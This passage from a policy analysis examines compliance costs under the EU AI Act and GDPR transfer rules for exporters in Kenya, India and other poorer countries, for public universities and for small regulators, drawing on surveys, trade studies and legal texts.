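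## Exporters in poorer countries: evidence from trade data and exporter surveys

An EU rule can bind a software firm in Nairobi or Dhaka that has no office, server or employee in Europe. It can also cost a firm money without binding it, because European customers pass their own obligations on to suppliers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes four ways the AI Act can affect such a firm, using banks and technology companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt as cases.

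The most direct source of compliance demands on exporters is the law itself. The EU AI Act covers foreign providers that sell an AI system in the EU, as well as foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used there. A contract with a European customer may still require a firm outside the Act's scope to provide test results, allow audits, report incidents and pay compensation if something goes wrong. Some customers want this kind of evidence before they will discuss a contract, which makes it a condition of entering the market. A regulator at home, an investor or a parent company may also ask how the firm controls its AI, even if nobody is sure that the Act applies.

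The technical file required by law is a fixed cost, but the cost of answering customers' questionnaires grows with the number of customers, because each may send a different one. This burden is heaviest for firms with many small accounts. Okoro and Radeljić warn that customers may ask for more than the law requires of the supplier. Suppliers can in principle negotiate, but a small firm selling to a large bank is in a poor position to refuse.

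The paper is a legal analysis of public documents. It uses no interviews or confidential contracts and measures no costs, so it can show which costs are possible but not how common or large they are. It also treats the high-risk duties as already in force, although the EU had postponed them in July 2026. None of its four countries was low-income in the World Bank's July 2025 classification. South Africa was upper-middle-income and the other three were lower-middle-income.

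### A credit score from Nairobi

Suppose a company in Nairobi builds a system that scores loan applicants, and a lender in Spain uses the scores to decide who gets a loan. Annex III of the AI Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness, so the system is high-risk. If the company sells the system under its own name, the company is the provider and has the same duties as the ten-person company with the CV-screening tool. Those duties apply even if the system runs on a server in Kenya, because the lender uses the output in the EU.

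Other arrangements lead to very different duties:

| Arrangement | Probable position under the AI Act | What the Kenyan firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| It sells credit scores to an EU lender under its own name | Provider of a high-risk system | Meet all of a provider's duties and appoint an EU representative |
| The lender puts its own name on the system | The lender normally becomes the provider | Supply documentation, known faults and access for testing |
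| It sells the lender a fraud-detection tool | Not high-risk as a credit score | Meet whatever the lender's contract demands |
| It labels training data for an EU scoring company | Supplier, not provider | Give the help set out in its contract |
| It is a bank that scores Kenyan borrowers with an EU vendor's system | Outside the Act if nobody uses the output in the EU | Follow the vendor's conditions of use |

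The second arrangement may be the cheapest for a small vendor, because the lender takes over the conformity assessment and registration. But the lender will probably pay less for the system, so the vendor would still bear part of the compliance cost, even though the law places the duty on the lender. The vendor also does not build its own reputation in Europe.

The rules also affect suppliers of components and services, because the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each of them. In July 2026 the European Union made breaches of this duty subject to fines, which gives European companies another reason to insist on these agreements. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

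The Act has no detailed test of when somebody "uses" an output in the EU, so its reach over exporters is unclear. For example, a Spanish bank's head office might see Kenyan scores on a group-wide dashboard but never act on them, or an analyst in Nairobi might review each score and send only a recommendation to Madrid. Okoro and Radeljić think that human review does not necessarily take the output outside the Act, but they found little official guidance on such cases. A small exporter may therefore have to pay a lawyer just to learn whether it has to comply.

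The system's classification would be the same if the company were in Johannesburg, Lagos or Cairo, but its location may affect how much of the work it has already done for other reasons. South African banks, for example, operate under well-established rules on outsourcing and risk management, and Kenyan digital lenders under rules on credit and data protection. Firms can reuse some of the records they keep under these rules, which reduces the hours they need for the AI Act. But domestic law does not determine whether a firm is a provider under the Act or which risk class its product falls into. Okoro and Radeljić add that a bank with mature controls may know little about a vendor's model, while a fintech company may have detailed test results and no legal paperwork. They present these as possibilities, not as findings about firms in any of the four countries.

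### Two disadvantages tied to location

Under Article 22 of the AI Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a high-risk system there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the declaration of conformity and the technical file, keeps copies for the authorities for ten years and answers their requests. It must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the law. Article 22 contains no exception for small firms, and the July 2026 amendment did not change it.

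An EU competitor does not have to pay for a representative. Suppose, for illustration, that a representative charges €5,000 a year. The fee would equal 10% of European revenue for a firm with annual European sales of €50,000, and 1% for a firm with sales of €500,000. The fee is set at European prices, so low wages at home do not reduce it. Representatives may charge unfamiliar firms more because they face legal risk themselves if the paperwork is poor.

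Some makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, may eventually have certain AI Act duties limited, possibly including those in Article 22. The European Union has told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws offer equivalent protection. This would not help a company that sells credit scores or ranks job applicants, because the power covers only AI in regulated products.

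The other disadvantage is in access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision before full compliance. Every EU country must take part in at least one by August 2027. Article 62 gives priority access to SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU. A small firm from Dhaka without either may still apply if it meets the entry conditions, but it gets no priority. The amendment left this rule in place too. Priority matters only when a sandbox has more applicants than places.

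The amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox, which would give priority to SMEs and small mid-caps. It states no condition about where they are based. Few small exporters could use the sandbox, however, because it would cover only systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

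A foreign firm could avoid both disadvantages by opening an EU subsidiary that acts as the provider. But for a firm with a few European customers, a subsidiary would probably cost more than a representative, and the firm would lose one of the main attractions of selling software online, which is not needing an office abroad.

### What Indian exporters reported about data rules

No exporter has yet complied with the AI Act's high-risk duties, so the measured evidence again comes from data protection. The EU restricts the export of personal data, which affects any foreign firm that handles European payrolls, medical records or customer calls. *International Data Flows and Privacy*, a World Bank working paper by Mattoo and Meltzer (2018), estimates that in 2015 developing countries sold the EU about $7 billion of data-processing, information and computer services and $43 billion of other business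 services. In a column for VoxEU, Mattoo and Meltzer add that a fifth of the total came from Africa. The $50 billion is the value of trade the rules could affect, not an estimate of exporters' losses.

Personal data can leave the EU freely for a country with an adequacy decision, an EU finding that the country protects it well enough. For other countries, firms usually use standard contractual clauses, in which the foreign firm promises to protect the data to EU standards. Multinationals can instead adopt binding corporate rules, a regulator-approved privacy code for transfers within the group.

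India had to rely on these contracts because a review commissioned by the EU in 2010 found its privacy law inadequate. Europe nevertheless bought about 23% of its exports of information technology and related services in 2016–17. In 2013 the Indian software industry's association, NASSCOM, and the Data Security Council of India asked exporters about the effect of the EU's rules. Mattoo and Meltzer report the main results:

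| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Used standard contractual clauses | 90% of respondents |
| Time needed for the clauses | More than three months on average, according to over half |
| Time needed for binding corporate rules | More than six months, according to the few firms that used them |
| Lost deals over data protection concerns | 67% |
| Estimated value of lost business above $10 million | Nearly two-fifths |
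| Estimated value of lost business from $1 million to $10 million | Another third |

In their paper, Mattoo and Meltzer attribute the three-month figure to more than half of the respondents, but in the VoxEU column they give it less precisely, as the average for the clauses in general.

The survey is good evidence that the contracts were slow and that many exporters saw them as an obstacle, but much weaker evidence of how much business was lost. An industry association has an interest in high numbers, and nobody verified the answers independently. A deal that one Indian firm lost may have gone to another Indian firm. Some customers may have backed out because they doubted that their data would be safe, not because of the paperwork. The lost business is revenue rather than profit, and the survey took place five years before the stricter GDPR applied.

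Respondents accounted for about 45% of the industry's revenue, so large companies probably dominate the results. A three-month delay would most hurt small firms that cannot pay their staff while they wait for a contract, and an exporter survey would miss any that had given up selling to Europe.

Contractual clauses seem to suit small firms badly for other reasons too. Ouro-Nimini Hansen (2025), in *Navigating Cross-Border Data Flows and the GDPR*, a study for Sweden's National Board of Trade, notes that the parties have to draft new clauses whenever the scope of the data processing changes. They may also need auditors and specialists who can trace where the data goes. Independent small suppliers can't use binding corporate rules instead, because those rules work only within a group of companies.

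Some of the difficulty is beyond the exporter's control. Since the EU's highest court ruled on Facebook's data transfers in 2020, companies sending personal data out of the EU under a contract must also check whether the destination country protects the data in practice, including from its own security services. A firm in Dhaka could sign the clauses and pay for the audits and still lose a customer because of its government's surveillance powers.

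### A national law or a contract for each customer

A government could spare its exporters the contracts by passing a privacy law that the EU accepts as adequate. But Mattoo and Meltzer point out that a national law applies to every firm in the country, including those that never handle European data. Contracts put the cost only on the firms that export.

Whether an EU-style law or contracts cost less depends on how many firms export to the EU. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 1,000 firms that handle personal data. The law would cost each of them €2,000, or €2 million altogether, while contracts would cost each exporter to the EU €15,000. The law is cheaper only if at least 134 of the firms, or about 13%, export to the EU. If 50 do, the contracts cost €750,000 and the law costs the economy almost three times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of a regulator and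 the benefit of better privacy to the country's own citizens, which may be the best reason to pass such a law.

Mattoo and Meltzer cite the Philippines as a warning. Its government prepared a privacy law to keep access to the European market, but changed course after US firms operating there suspended investment plans because they expected higher costs. A law designed for one export market can therefore drive away business from another.

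Passing a similar law also does not guarantee an adequacy decision. Mattoo and Meltzer cite a 2012 study by Greenleaf, who looked at 39 countries outside Europe that had adopted data protection laws after the EU's 1995 directive and rated 32 of the laws as very or highly similar to it. Yet by 2018 only five countries outside Europe had a national adequacy decision: Argentina, Canada, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay. The EU also examines enforcement, the courts and government access to data. Mattoo and Meltzer object that the 2010 review of India did not consider what level of enforcement would be appropriate for a country with India's resources.

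The choice is starker for AI, because the AI Act has nothing like an adequacy decision. If Kenya copied the Act, a Kenyan provider would still have to assess its own product for the EU market, sign the EU declaration and appoint a representative. Local firms might learn the rules sooner, and exporters could reuse some of their documents. But firms that sell only in Kenya would have to pay for compliance, and exporters would gain no easier legal access to the EU market.

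### Adequacy decisions and digital trade

Economists usually estimate the effect of such decisions with a gravity model. It predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and from factors that help or hinder trade between them, such as distance, a common language or a trade agreement. Researchers can then test whether countries trade more or less than predicted once a new rule applies.

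Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026), in *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club*, found that an adequacy decision raised digital trade between the EU and the country concerned by 7% to 9% compared with non-digital trade. This published estimate should replace the widely quoted range of 6% to 14%, which comes from the earlier working paper, *Digital trade, data protection and EU adequacy decisions*. The United States accounted for most of the effect in the working paper.

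Countries that hold adequacy decisions also trade more digital services with one another, but only if the US is included. In a discussion-paper version, Ferracane and colleagues describe the group as a de facto club that discriminates against outsiders. A Spanish company can send its customer records to Uruguay without extra safeguards but needs contractual clauses and checks to send them to Bangladesh. Some of the members' gain may therefore be business that outsiders lost, though the 7% to 9% estimate does not measure how much.

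Just over a dozen countries and territories had an adequacy decision in late 2024. Several were tiny, such as Andorra, Jersey and the Faroe Islands. The larger ones were Argentina, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Uruguay and the United States, though the decisions for Canada and the US covered only some organisations. None was in Africa or South Asia, and none was low-income or lower-middle-income.

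The estimate is a poor guide to what Kenya or Bangladesh would gain. The countries that received adequacy decisions already had strong regulators, and most had rich economies with established service industries. A country with few firms able to sell to Europe would have less trade to increase. Ouro-Nimini Hansen also notes that the EU reviews its adequacy decisions and can withdraw them. The EU's highest court has twice struck down the arrangement with the United States.

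### EU-style data laws and trade within Africa

African governments have adopted EU-style data laws quickly. Ferracane, González Ugarte and van der Marel report in *The Brussels effect in Africa* that seven of the continent's 54 countries had a comprehensive data protection law in 2010 and 36 had one in 2023. By then, 26 countries allowed personal data to leave only under conditions similar to the EU's. Another 14 had stricter controls, such as requiring local processing or government approval, and the remaining 14 had no restrictions.

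The three researchers used a gravity model to test whether pairs of African countries with the same type of rule traded more digital services with each other. They allowed two years for a rule to take effect and measured digital services against other services, which should be less sensitive to data rules. Converted from their regression results into percentages, the main estimates are:

| Rule shared by both countries | Digital services trade between them |
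|---|---|
| Comprehensive data protection law | 4% to 6% lower |
| EU-style conditions on data transfers | 6% to 8% lower |
| Stricter controls on data transfers | No significant difference |
| No restrictions on data transfers | About 11% higher |

The ranges reflect four definitions of digital services. The first row comes from a simpler regression than the others. In a regression that included both data protection laws and transfer rules, the estimated loss from the laws rose to between 8% and 10%. Adding the loss from the transfer conditions implies that two countries with both parts of the EU model traded about 15% less than two with neither.

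The poorest countries account for much of the loss. The effect of a shared data protection law was about 11% worse for pairs of low-income countries than for pairs of upper-middle-income ones, and about 12% worse for pairs from different income groups. Pairs of lower-middle-income countries, such as Kenya and Nigeria, did not differ significantly from the upper-middle-income pairs. Ferracane and colleagues attribute the pattern to compliance costs, which firms in richer countries can recover more easily. The theory of fixed costs predicts this pattern for firms that sell at local prices.

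The strictest rules had no measurable effect on trade, which also fits this explanation badly. If compliance costs reduced trade, these rules should have reduced it most. Ferracane and colleagues suggest that governments with strict rules may not enforce them, or that political ties matter more for trade between those countries. Both are plausible, but weak enforcement could be just as common among the countries with EU-style rules. Ferracane and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study of 143 economies, which found that strong domestic data protection was associated with more digital trade.

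The trade figures are a more serious weakness. African countries report little of their services trade, so the database fills many gaps with estimates. Some of these estimates come from gravity models, so the study tests a gravity model partly on figures that a gravity model produced. Ferracane and colleagues used extensive controls to reduce the problem but still advise caution. They also could not rule out that countries with other trade problems were more likely to adopt EU-style laws.

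Their best-known estimate is that open data transfers across Africa could raise regional digital services trade by up to 11%, or $135 million. This is probably too high, because they applied the 11% to all such trade, about $1.2 billion, including trade between pairs of countries that already had no restrictions.

The study does not cover exports to Europe, which could move in the opposite direction. According to Mattoo and Meltzer's column, Africa sold the EU about $10 billion of digitally delivered services in 2015. This is roughly eight times the trade within Africa, though the definitions and years differ. A government might reasonably accept a small loss in regional trade in exchange for better access to Europe. For data, that access depends on an adequacy decision, which no African country had in late 2024. No such decision exists for AI.

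### What product standards cost exporters

Exporters of goods have dealt with foreign technical rules for much longer, so there are cost figures from firms that have complied with them. *The cost of compliance with product standards for firms in developing countries*, by Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson, uses a World Bank survey of manufacturers and farm businesses in 16 developing countries. Firms reported what they had spent to meet the requirements of their export markets, for example on redesigning products or changing a plant. Wilson's slides on the wider project put its full size at 619 firms in 17 countries.

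The set-up cost averaged about $425,000 per firm, or 4.7% of the firm's annual value added. These figures imply that a typical respondent added about $9 million of value a year, far more than an ordinary small firm. A firm that added $500,000 would spend 85% of it on the same bill. Small firms probably face smaller bills because they have fewer products and production lines to change, but the averages do not show how much smaller.

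Meeting the standards also raised running costs, because it took extra labour and capital. Maskus and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in compliance investment raises variable production costs by between 0.06% and 0.13%. For a firm that had to invest 10% more, those costs would rise by about 0.6% to 1.3%. Over a large volume of exports, this increase can outweigh the initial investment.

A food exporter may have to test every batch, whereas most of the cost of AI compliance is probably fixed, which is worse for small exporters. The survey is also more than twenty years old and covers physical goods, so its dollar figures are a poor guide to the price of a conformity assessment for software. It is mainly useful as a check on forecasts, because it shows that complying with foreign rules cost exporters real money both before and after they began to sell.

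Meeting a standard can also raise exports, because it can show distant buyers that an unknown supplier's product is good enough. Chen, Wilson and Otsuki (2012), in *Standards and Export Decisions*, used the same World Bank survey and found that quality standards were associated with larger exports and sales to more markets, and certification procedures with smaller exports and sales to fewer markets. These are correlations, and better firms may be more willing to take on demanding standards. But the contrast is plausible, since a quality standard can improve the product, while a certification procedure mainly adds the cost of proving the product's quality.

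An AI exporter could benefit from the CE mark in the same way, if buyers trust a mark that usually rests on self-assessment. A lender in Madrid that does not trust it may still ask a company in Nairobi for an independent audit, and the company would then pay for both the mark and the audit.

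## Public universities: legal duties, research rules and case reports

A public university can have three roles under the EU AI Act at once. It is largely exempt as a research institution, a deployer when its admissions office buys a ranking tool, and also a provider if it builds the tool itself. As a provider, it has much the same duties as the ten-person company with the CV-screening tool. The definition of a provider includes public authorities and applies even if the system is free of charge, according to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

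### From the laboratory to the admissions office

The Act has two research exemptions. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Suppose a data science department trains a model on ten years of student records to predict which applicants will graduate. The Act does not apply as long as the department uses the model only to write a paper.

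The department might next run a pilot in which the model scores this year's applications, then compare the scores with the admissions committee's decisions. If the pilot is meant to show whether the model is good enough for admissions, it is probably real-world testing, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The university can run such a test before finishing the conformity assessment, but it must meet conditions including a written testing plan and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved.

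The exemption ends altogether when admissions officers look at the scores while making decisions. The university has then put the system into service, a term that includes a developer's first use of its own system. From 2 December 2027, the risk controls, technical file, quality management system and conformity assessment must be ready by the day of that first use. A department that wrote the model for a paper may have kept few of the necessary records, and might have to reconstruct where the data came from or retrain the model. If the university later gives the tool to a neighbouring university, the first university remains the provider and the neighbour becomes a deployer.

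Ireland's Higher Education Authority puts the boundary in roughly the same place for teaching tools. Its guidance, *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning* (O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the exemption lapses once a tool enters routine teaching, credit-bearing modules or assessment. Pilots may remain exempt, according to the guidance, if participation is voluntary, the effects are limited and no grade depends on the result. Exempting a pilot is reasonable if it is meant only to produce a publication, but harder to reconcile with the rule on real-world testing if the university already plans to adopt the tool.

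O'Sullivan and colleagues advise universities to set up a process for noticing when an experiment becomes part of teaching. That process adds work, because somebody has to know what every department is trying out. Whereas a ten-person company knows when it launches a product, a university department may put a system into service without anyone outside the department realising it.

The exemptions also do not cover ordinary commercial AI tools that a laboratory buys. These remain subject to the Act, although most carry few duties. A CV-ranking system still counts as a hiring system if a university uses it to choose postdoctoral researchers.

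### Why admissions, marking and exam monitoring are high-risk

Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Recital 56*, which gives reasons for the list, describes AI in education as important for teaching digital skills but raises concerns about decisions that shape a person's later opportunities. A student whom a system wrongly places in a lower-level course may never know how the mistake affected them.

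The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 and Limante (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, a presentation by a legal officer at the EU's AI Office, give examples on both sides of the line:

| Activity | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Scoring applications and transcripts to determine eligibility | Answering applicants' questions; translating and sorting their files |
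| Marking | Proposing marks that count towards a final grade | Giving feedback on practice work; averaging marks that teachers have given |
| Exams | Watching for forbidden notes or devices in the exam room | Checking homework for plagiarism |

The draft also treats a system as high-risk if it judges scholarship eligibility from a student's income and family size, because the money may determine whether the student can enrol. These examples could still change in the final version. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

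Whether a marking tool is high-risk depends on how the university uses its output, so a tool can become high-risk without any change to its code. Under the draft, a system that only helps students improve is not high-risk. A learning assistant becomes high-risk if it also produces end-of-unit reports that teachers use when they set grades. If the vendor sold the tool only for feedback and the university used it for grading, the university would have changed the tool's purpose and could become its provider.

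The Act further complicates exam monitoring by banning systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera system that looks for a hidden phone is high-risk but lawful. If it also infers from students' faces that they are nervous, the university may not use that function. O'Sullivan and colleagues advise universities to ask vendors of "engagement" or "attention" tools whether their products try to infer emotions. This check adds work even when the product turns out not to be high-risk.

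Software that claims to detect AI-written essays is harder to classify. Limante's plagiarism example involves comparing homework with a database, not live monitoring. O'Sullivan and colleagues are more worried about detectors whose results are used directly in disciplinary decisions, especially if nobody can explain how they reached those results. A university could reasonably conclude that such a detector is not exam monitoring and still face a legal challenge from a student it punished.

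### Lecturers who mark with a chatbot

Some academics already use general-purpose chatbots to mark students' work, often without telling their university. In Times Higher Education's *Looming EU AI act could force universities to ‘change everything’* (2026), Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association warned this could be illegal once the high-risk rules apply. He also said the large language models do not meet the requirements on transparency and training data, and that universities that have built their own formal AI tools face similar problems.

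The draft guidelines, which came out a month after Jørgensen spoke, support his view that marking with AI is high-risk when the marks count towards a final grade. His statement about the models is less certain, because the high-risk duties apply to a system built for a particular use, and a general chatbot is not usually sold for marking. The university may therefore unintentionally become the provider of a marking system. O'Sullivan and colleagues place the responsibility on the institution, not the individual lecturer.

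The university would then need a technical file for a model it cannot inspect, possibly without help from the chatbot's developer. Many universities will probably forbid the practice instead. The compliance budget would show almost no cost, but lecturers would go back to marking in the evenings. Students might get fairer marks or wait longer for them, and neither effect would appear in the university's accounts.

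### Impact assessments and registration

A public university that buys high-risk AI tools rather than building them has two duties that most private companies do not. Before it first uses a tool, it must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, such as the risk that an admissions tool discriminates against disabled applicants. It must also register itself and its use of the tool in an EU database (European Commission, *Article 49*).

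A private university may also have to carry out the assessment. Finch and Butt (2025), in *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability*, note that the duty also covers organisations that provide public services, which can be private. The duty to register use is more specific to the public sector. The Act applies it to public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf, and an autonomous university might dispute whether it is an authority in this sense. Limante says the registration duty applies to the public sector generally, so a cautious public university would register.

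The July 2026 amendment makes the assessment somewhat cheaper, because a university that has already written a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR can refer to it or copy the relevant parts. The European Union also told the AI Office to develop a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. Even with both changes, a university still needs someone who understands both the software and the admissions process.

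The assessment for each use takes roughly the same amount of work whatever the university's size. If it took 80 hours (an invented figure), that would be 2.4 minutes per student at a university with 2,000 students and about seven seconds at one with 40,000. The work of giving applicants explanations grows with the number of applicants. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* describes a right to an explanation of the system's role in decisions that seriously harm a person's interests. If 2% of 10,000 rejected applicants asked for one and each answer took an hour, the admissions office would need another 200 hours a year.

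Registration takes less work but can restrict what a university buys. Taylor Wessing notes that public deployers may not use a high-risk system that is not in the database. A small vendor that registers late could therefore lose its public customers while still negotiating with private ones. Universities may respond by inviting bids only from established suppliers, which would pass part of their compliance problem back to small firms.

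### Whether a public university can count as a small firm

The Act lets SMEs and small mid-caps provide their technical documentation on a simplified form. Few public universities could qualify, because most have more than 250 staff and many have more than 750. A music conservatoire or a small teacher-training college might be below the staff limit, but the other parts of the definition would still be an obstacle.

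An SME has to be an enterprise, which the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation concerning the definition of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises* (2003) defines as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form. A college that sells professional courses would meet this definition more easily than one that depends on a state grant. The Recommendation's annex also excludes an enterprise from SME status if public bodies directly or indirectly control 25% or more of its capital or voting rights.

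The annex makes exceptions for certain investors, including universities. These exceptions help a company in which a university has invested, but they do not make the university itself an SME.

The amended AI Act leaves some doubt about whether the public-control limit applies. Its definition of an SME refers to Article 2 of the annex, which contains the staff and financial limits, while the public-control limit is in Article 3. On a literal reading, a public college with 200 staff could use the simplified form if it counted as an enterprise. But recital 6 of the amending regulation refers to the definition in the annex as a whole, and Article 2 is hard to apply alone because later articles explain whose staff and turnover to count. The public-control limit therefore probably applies, though a college could argue that it does not.

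A firm with 25% public control probably cannot qualify as a small mid-cap under the AI Act either. The European Commission confirmed this exclusion in a written reply about state-aid rules. The AI Act takes its definition from a separate 2025 recommendation, so the reply is a strong hint but does not settle the question.

If the limit applies, a public college and a private college with 200 staff each would have different duties. In the table's example, each college builds and uses an admissions tool, and the private one is an independent enterprise within the financial limits.

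| Duty | Public college | Private college |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Full version | Simplified form |
| Quality management system | In proportion to its size | In proportion to its size, with some parts simplified |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Required | Required if the college provides a public service |
| Registration as a deployer | Required | Not normally required |
| Tool already in use before December 2027, design unchanged | Must comply by August 2030 | No deadline until the design changes significantly |

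The gap is narrower for the quality management system because the amended Article 17 allows every provider a proportionate system, with SMEs as the main example. A public college can therefore keep its procedures simple if they are still rigorous enough to ensure compliance.

The difference in the technical file may not be worth much money. The 2021 cost study for the Commission allowed 150 hours for preparing one. If the simplified form halved that time, the private college would save €2,400 at the study's hourly wage. The public college is treated unequally, but having to do the underlying testing and documentation costs it more than having to use the full form.

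### Companies that universities own

The public-control limit is more likely to matter for companies that universities set up to sell their research. *NMI Technologietransfer GmbH v EuroNorm GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) concerned a German company that had applied for a research grant reserved for SMEs. A scientific foundation owned 90% of the company, and people from ministries, a city, two higher education institutions and a chamber of commerce held nine of the 17 seats on the foundation's board. The body awarding the grants refused to treat the company as an SME.

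The company argued that the board did not run the foundation and that its members were volunteers. The Court held that neither the members' voluntary status nor their actual behaviour mattered. Public bodies have control in this sense if they jointly hold at least 25% of the capital or votes, even if they never coordinate. A university counts as a public body if it has legal personality, exists to meet a need in the general interest, and is mostly financed or controlled by the state or other public bodies. The Court left the German judges to decide whether the institutions in the case met this test.

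The judgment concerned state aid, but it interpreted the same wording that appears in the 2003 annex. Under that wording, an AI company could keep its SME status if a public university held 40% of it, as long as the university did not control the company in some other way. At 60%, the university would have a majority of the votes and the exception for university investors would no longer apply. A founder who needs the university's money may therefore have to give up the lighter paperwork for SMEs to get a larger investment.

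The Court reasoned that public bodies have resources that can help a firm overcome the disadvantages of being small. That is plausible for a company backed by a ministry, but less convincing for one whose parent university cannot fill its own legal posts. The rule treats both companies the same way.

The public-control limit also affects utilities. BDEW's *European SME Definition* reports that about 1,160 German energy and water companies, or 93% of the SMEs BDEW represents, are small but fail the official test. BDEW is an industry association that wants the limit abolished, so it has an interest in a high figure. Unlike most public universities, these utilities can recover some of their costs through customers' bills.

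In their review of 41 sources, Finch and Butt group public authorities with SMEs as organisations with too little capacity to turn the Act's duties into workable procedures. This describes a small public college better than the legal definition does, although a literature review cannot show how much the lack of capacity costs.

### Sharing the work between universities

O'Sullivan and colleagues expect Irish universities to need money for staff training, procurement, documentation and coordination between teaching, IT and legal offices. They recommend shared services and joint purchasing so that universities do not each have to check the same vendor. For costs, they cite the Commission's impact assessments, whose figures are for firms.

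The saving from sharing depends on which duties the universities can do once. If P is the cost of being a provider, D the cost of being a deployer and n the number of universities using the same tool, each university pays

P/n + D

In a hypothetical example, P, the cost universities can share, is €60,000, and D, the cost each must bear itself, is €5,000. A university that builds its own tool pays €65,000, while ten universities with a common tool pay €11,000 each. Adding more members saves little, because each university still has to assess its own use and train its own staff.

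The saving also disappears if the universities insist on different versions. A university that substantially modifies the shared tool to fit its own admissions policy may become a provider again. Joint purchasing is easier in countries where all universities rank applicants by the same national exam than where each department sets its own criteria.

### A public university in a poorer country

The EU AI Act does not normally apply when a public university in Nairobi uses AI to rank applicants for its own courses, but it can apply if somebody uses the ranking in the EU. Suppose the university runs a joint master's degree with a Spanish university and scores the applicants with a model it built itself, and the Spanish university admits students based on those scores. The Kenyan university could then be the provider of a high-risk system and need a representative in the EU. For a course with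 30 places, having staff read the applications would almost certainly be cheaper than complying.

A national law modelled on the Act would apply much more broadly because it would cover the university's ordinary admissions and marking. Under the 2021 study's assumptions, one system would require about 743 hours of staff time, which would cost roughly €4,500 at €6 an hour.

The low wage makes the burden look lighter than it may be. In a 2,000-hour working year, 743 hours is more than four months of one person's time. A firm could hire somebody at the local wage, but a public university under a hiring freeze could not, even if it had the money. If only one lawyer or data officer can do the work, the burden is the other work that person leaves undone, such as research contracts or ethics reviews. The estimate also excludes the quality management system, which a university building its first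 tool would have to set up.

A university can avoid most of this by buying a tool instead of building one. But it would then pay in foreign currency for a product whose price includes the vendor's compliance costs, and it would still have a deployer's duties. Its students and lecturers would also lose the chance to build a local tool. If a government copied the EU's relief for small firms, including the public-control limit, its public universities would not get that relief either.

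### Research data that crosses borders

The AI Act's research exemptions do not remove duties under the GDPR (Article 2), so a project exempt from all of the Act's high-risk duties may still need legal permission to move its data.

Suppose a Spanish and a Kenyan university want to train a model on chest X-rays from both countries. Sending identifiable Spanish records to Kenya is a transfer under the GDPR. Without an adequacy decision for Kenya, the Spanish university would normally need the same contractual clauses and checks as a company. Sending Kenyan records to Spain raises separate questions under Kenyan law. A third partner in another African country could add another set of rules, so the legal work grows with the number of countries, without any increase in the research grant.

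Delay may cost universities more than legal fees. If the clauses took three months, a two-year project would lose an eighth of its time, while researchers on fixed-term contracts would still need their salaries. Many Indian exporters took longer than three months. Universities may be slower than exporters because they have less commercial pressure to finish, or faster because they may use the same contract with a partner for several projects.

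The universities could also keep patient records where they are. Each would train the model on its own X-rays and share only the resulting changes to the model. Less personal data would cross borders, though the partners would still have to check whether the model reveals anything about patients. Every site would also need computers and technical staff. The Spanish university may already have both, while its Kenyan partner may have to buy computing time at world prices, so this design can raise the Kenyan partner's costs even as it saves the Spanish university legal work.

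## Regulators in poorer countries: budgets, staff and fees

A government that copies a risk-based AI law also has to pay to enforce it. Like the cost of a firm's technical file, much of that cost is fixed, because a country of half a million people needs many of the same specialists as a country of fifty million.

### What the state needs before the first case

| What the state needs | Purpose | Minimum size |
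|---|---|---|
| An authority | Keeping registers, inspecting firms, ordering changes, imposing fines | High: a head, a lawyer, an engineer, an investigator and office staff |
| Accredited assessors | Checking systems whose providers may not assess themselves | High: each assessor needs enough paying clients, and somebody has to check the assessors |
| Testing skills | Finding out whether a system works and whether it discriminates | High: a few specialists, computers and test data in local languages |
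| A complaints system | Receiving and sorting complaints | Low: the work grows with the number of complaints |
| Courts | Hearing appeals | Low in money, but judges who rarely see such a case gain little experience |

If A is the yearly cost of the core team, N the population and k the cost per inhabitant of handling cases, the law costs each inhabitant

A/N + k

Suppose the core team has twelve people, each costing $50,000 a year including rent and equipment. The total of $600,000 a year comes to about 1 cent per person in Kenya (roughly 55 million people), 4 cents in Rwanda (14 million), $1.20 in Cape Verde (half a million) and almost $7 in the Cayman Islands (89,000).

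Assessment firms also need enough clients to cover their costs. Three specialists who together cost $150,000 a year and charge $15,000 per assessment need ten clients a year, which a small country may not have. A government that copies the EU AI Act closely can postpone this problem, because the Act lets providers assess most of the high-risk systems it lists themselves. If a country with too few clients requires outside audits, its firms would have to buy them abroad.

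The Cayman Islands are rich, so their difficulty comes from their small size alone. They have no dedicated AI regulator, and Deasey-Weinstein, writing from inside the territory's digital strategy task force in *When the framework doesn't fit*, thinks building one would be illogical at their scale. The task force wants to add AI duties to the work of the financial regulator and the ombudsman instead. CNPD's *Annual report 2024* (2025) describes a similar approach in Luxembourg, where the data protection authority is the proposed regulator for the AI Act. Using an existing office saves the cost of another director, accountant and building, but each country must still pay for an engineer who can test a model, unless several countries share one.

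### How far the EU has got

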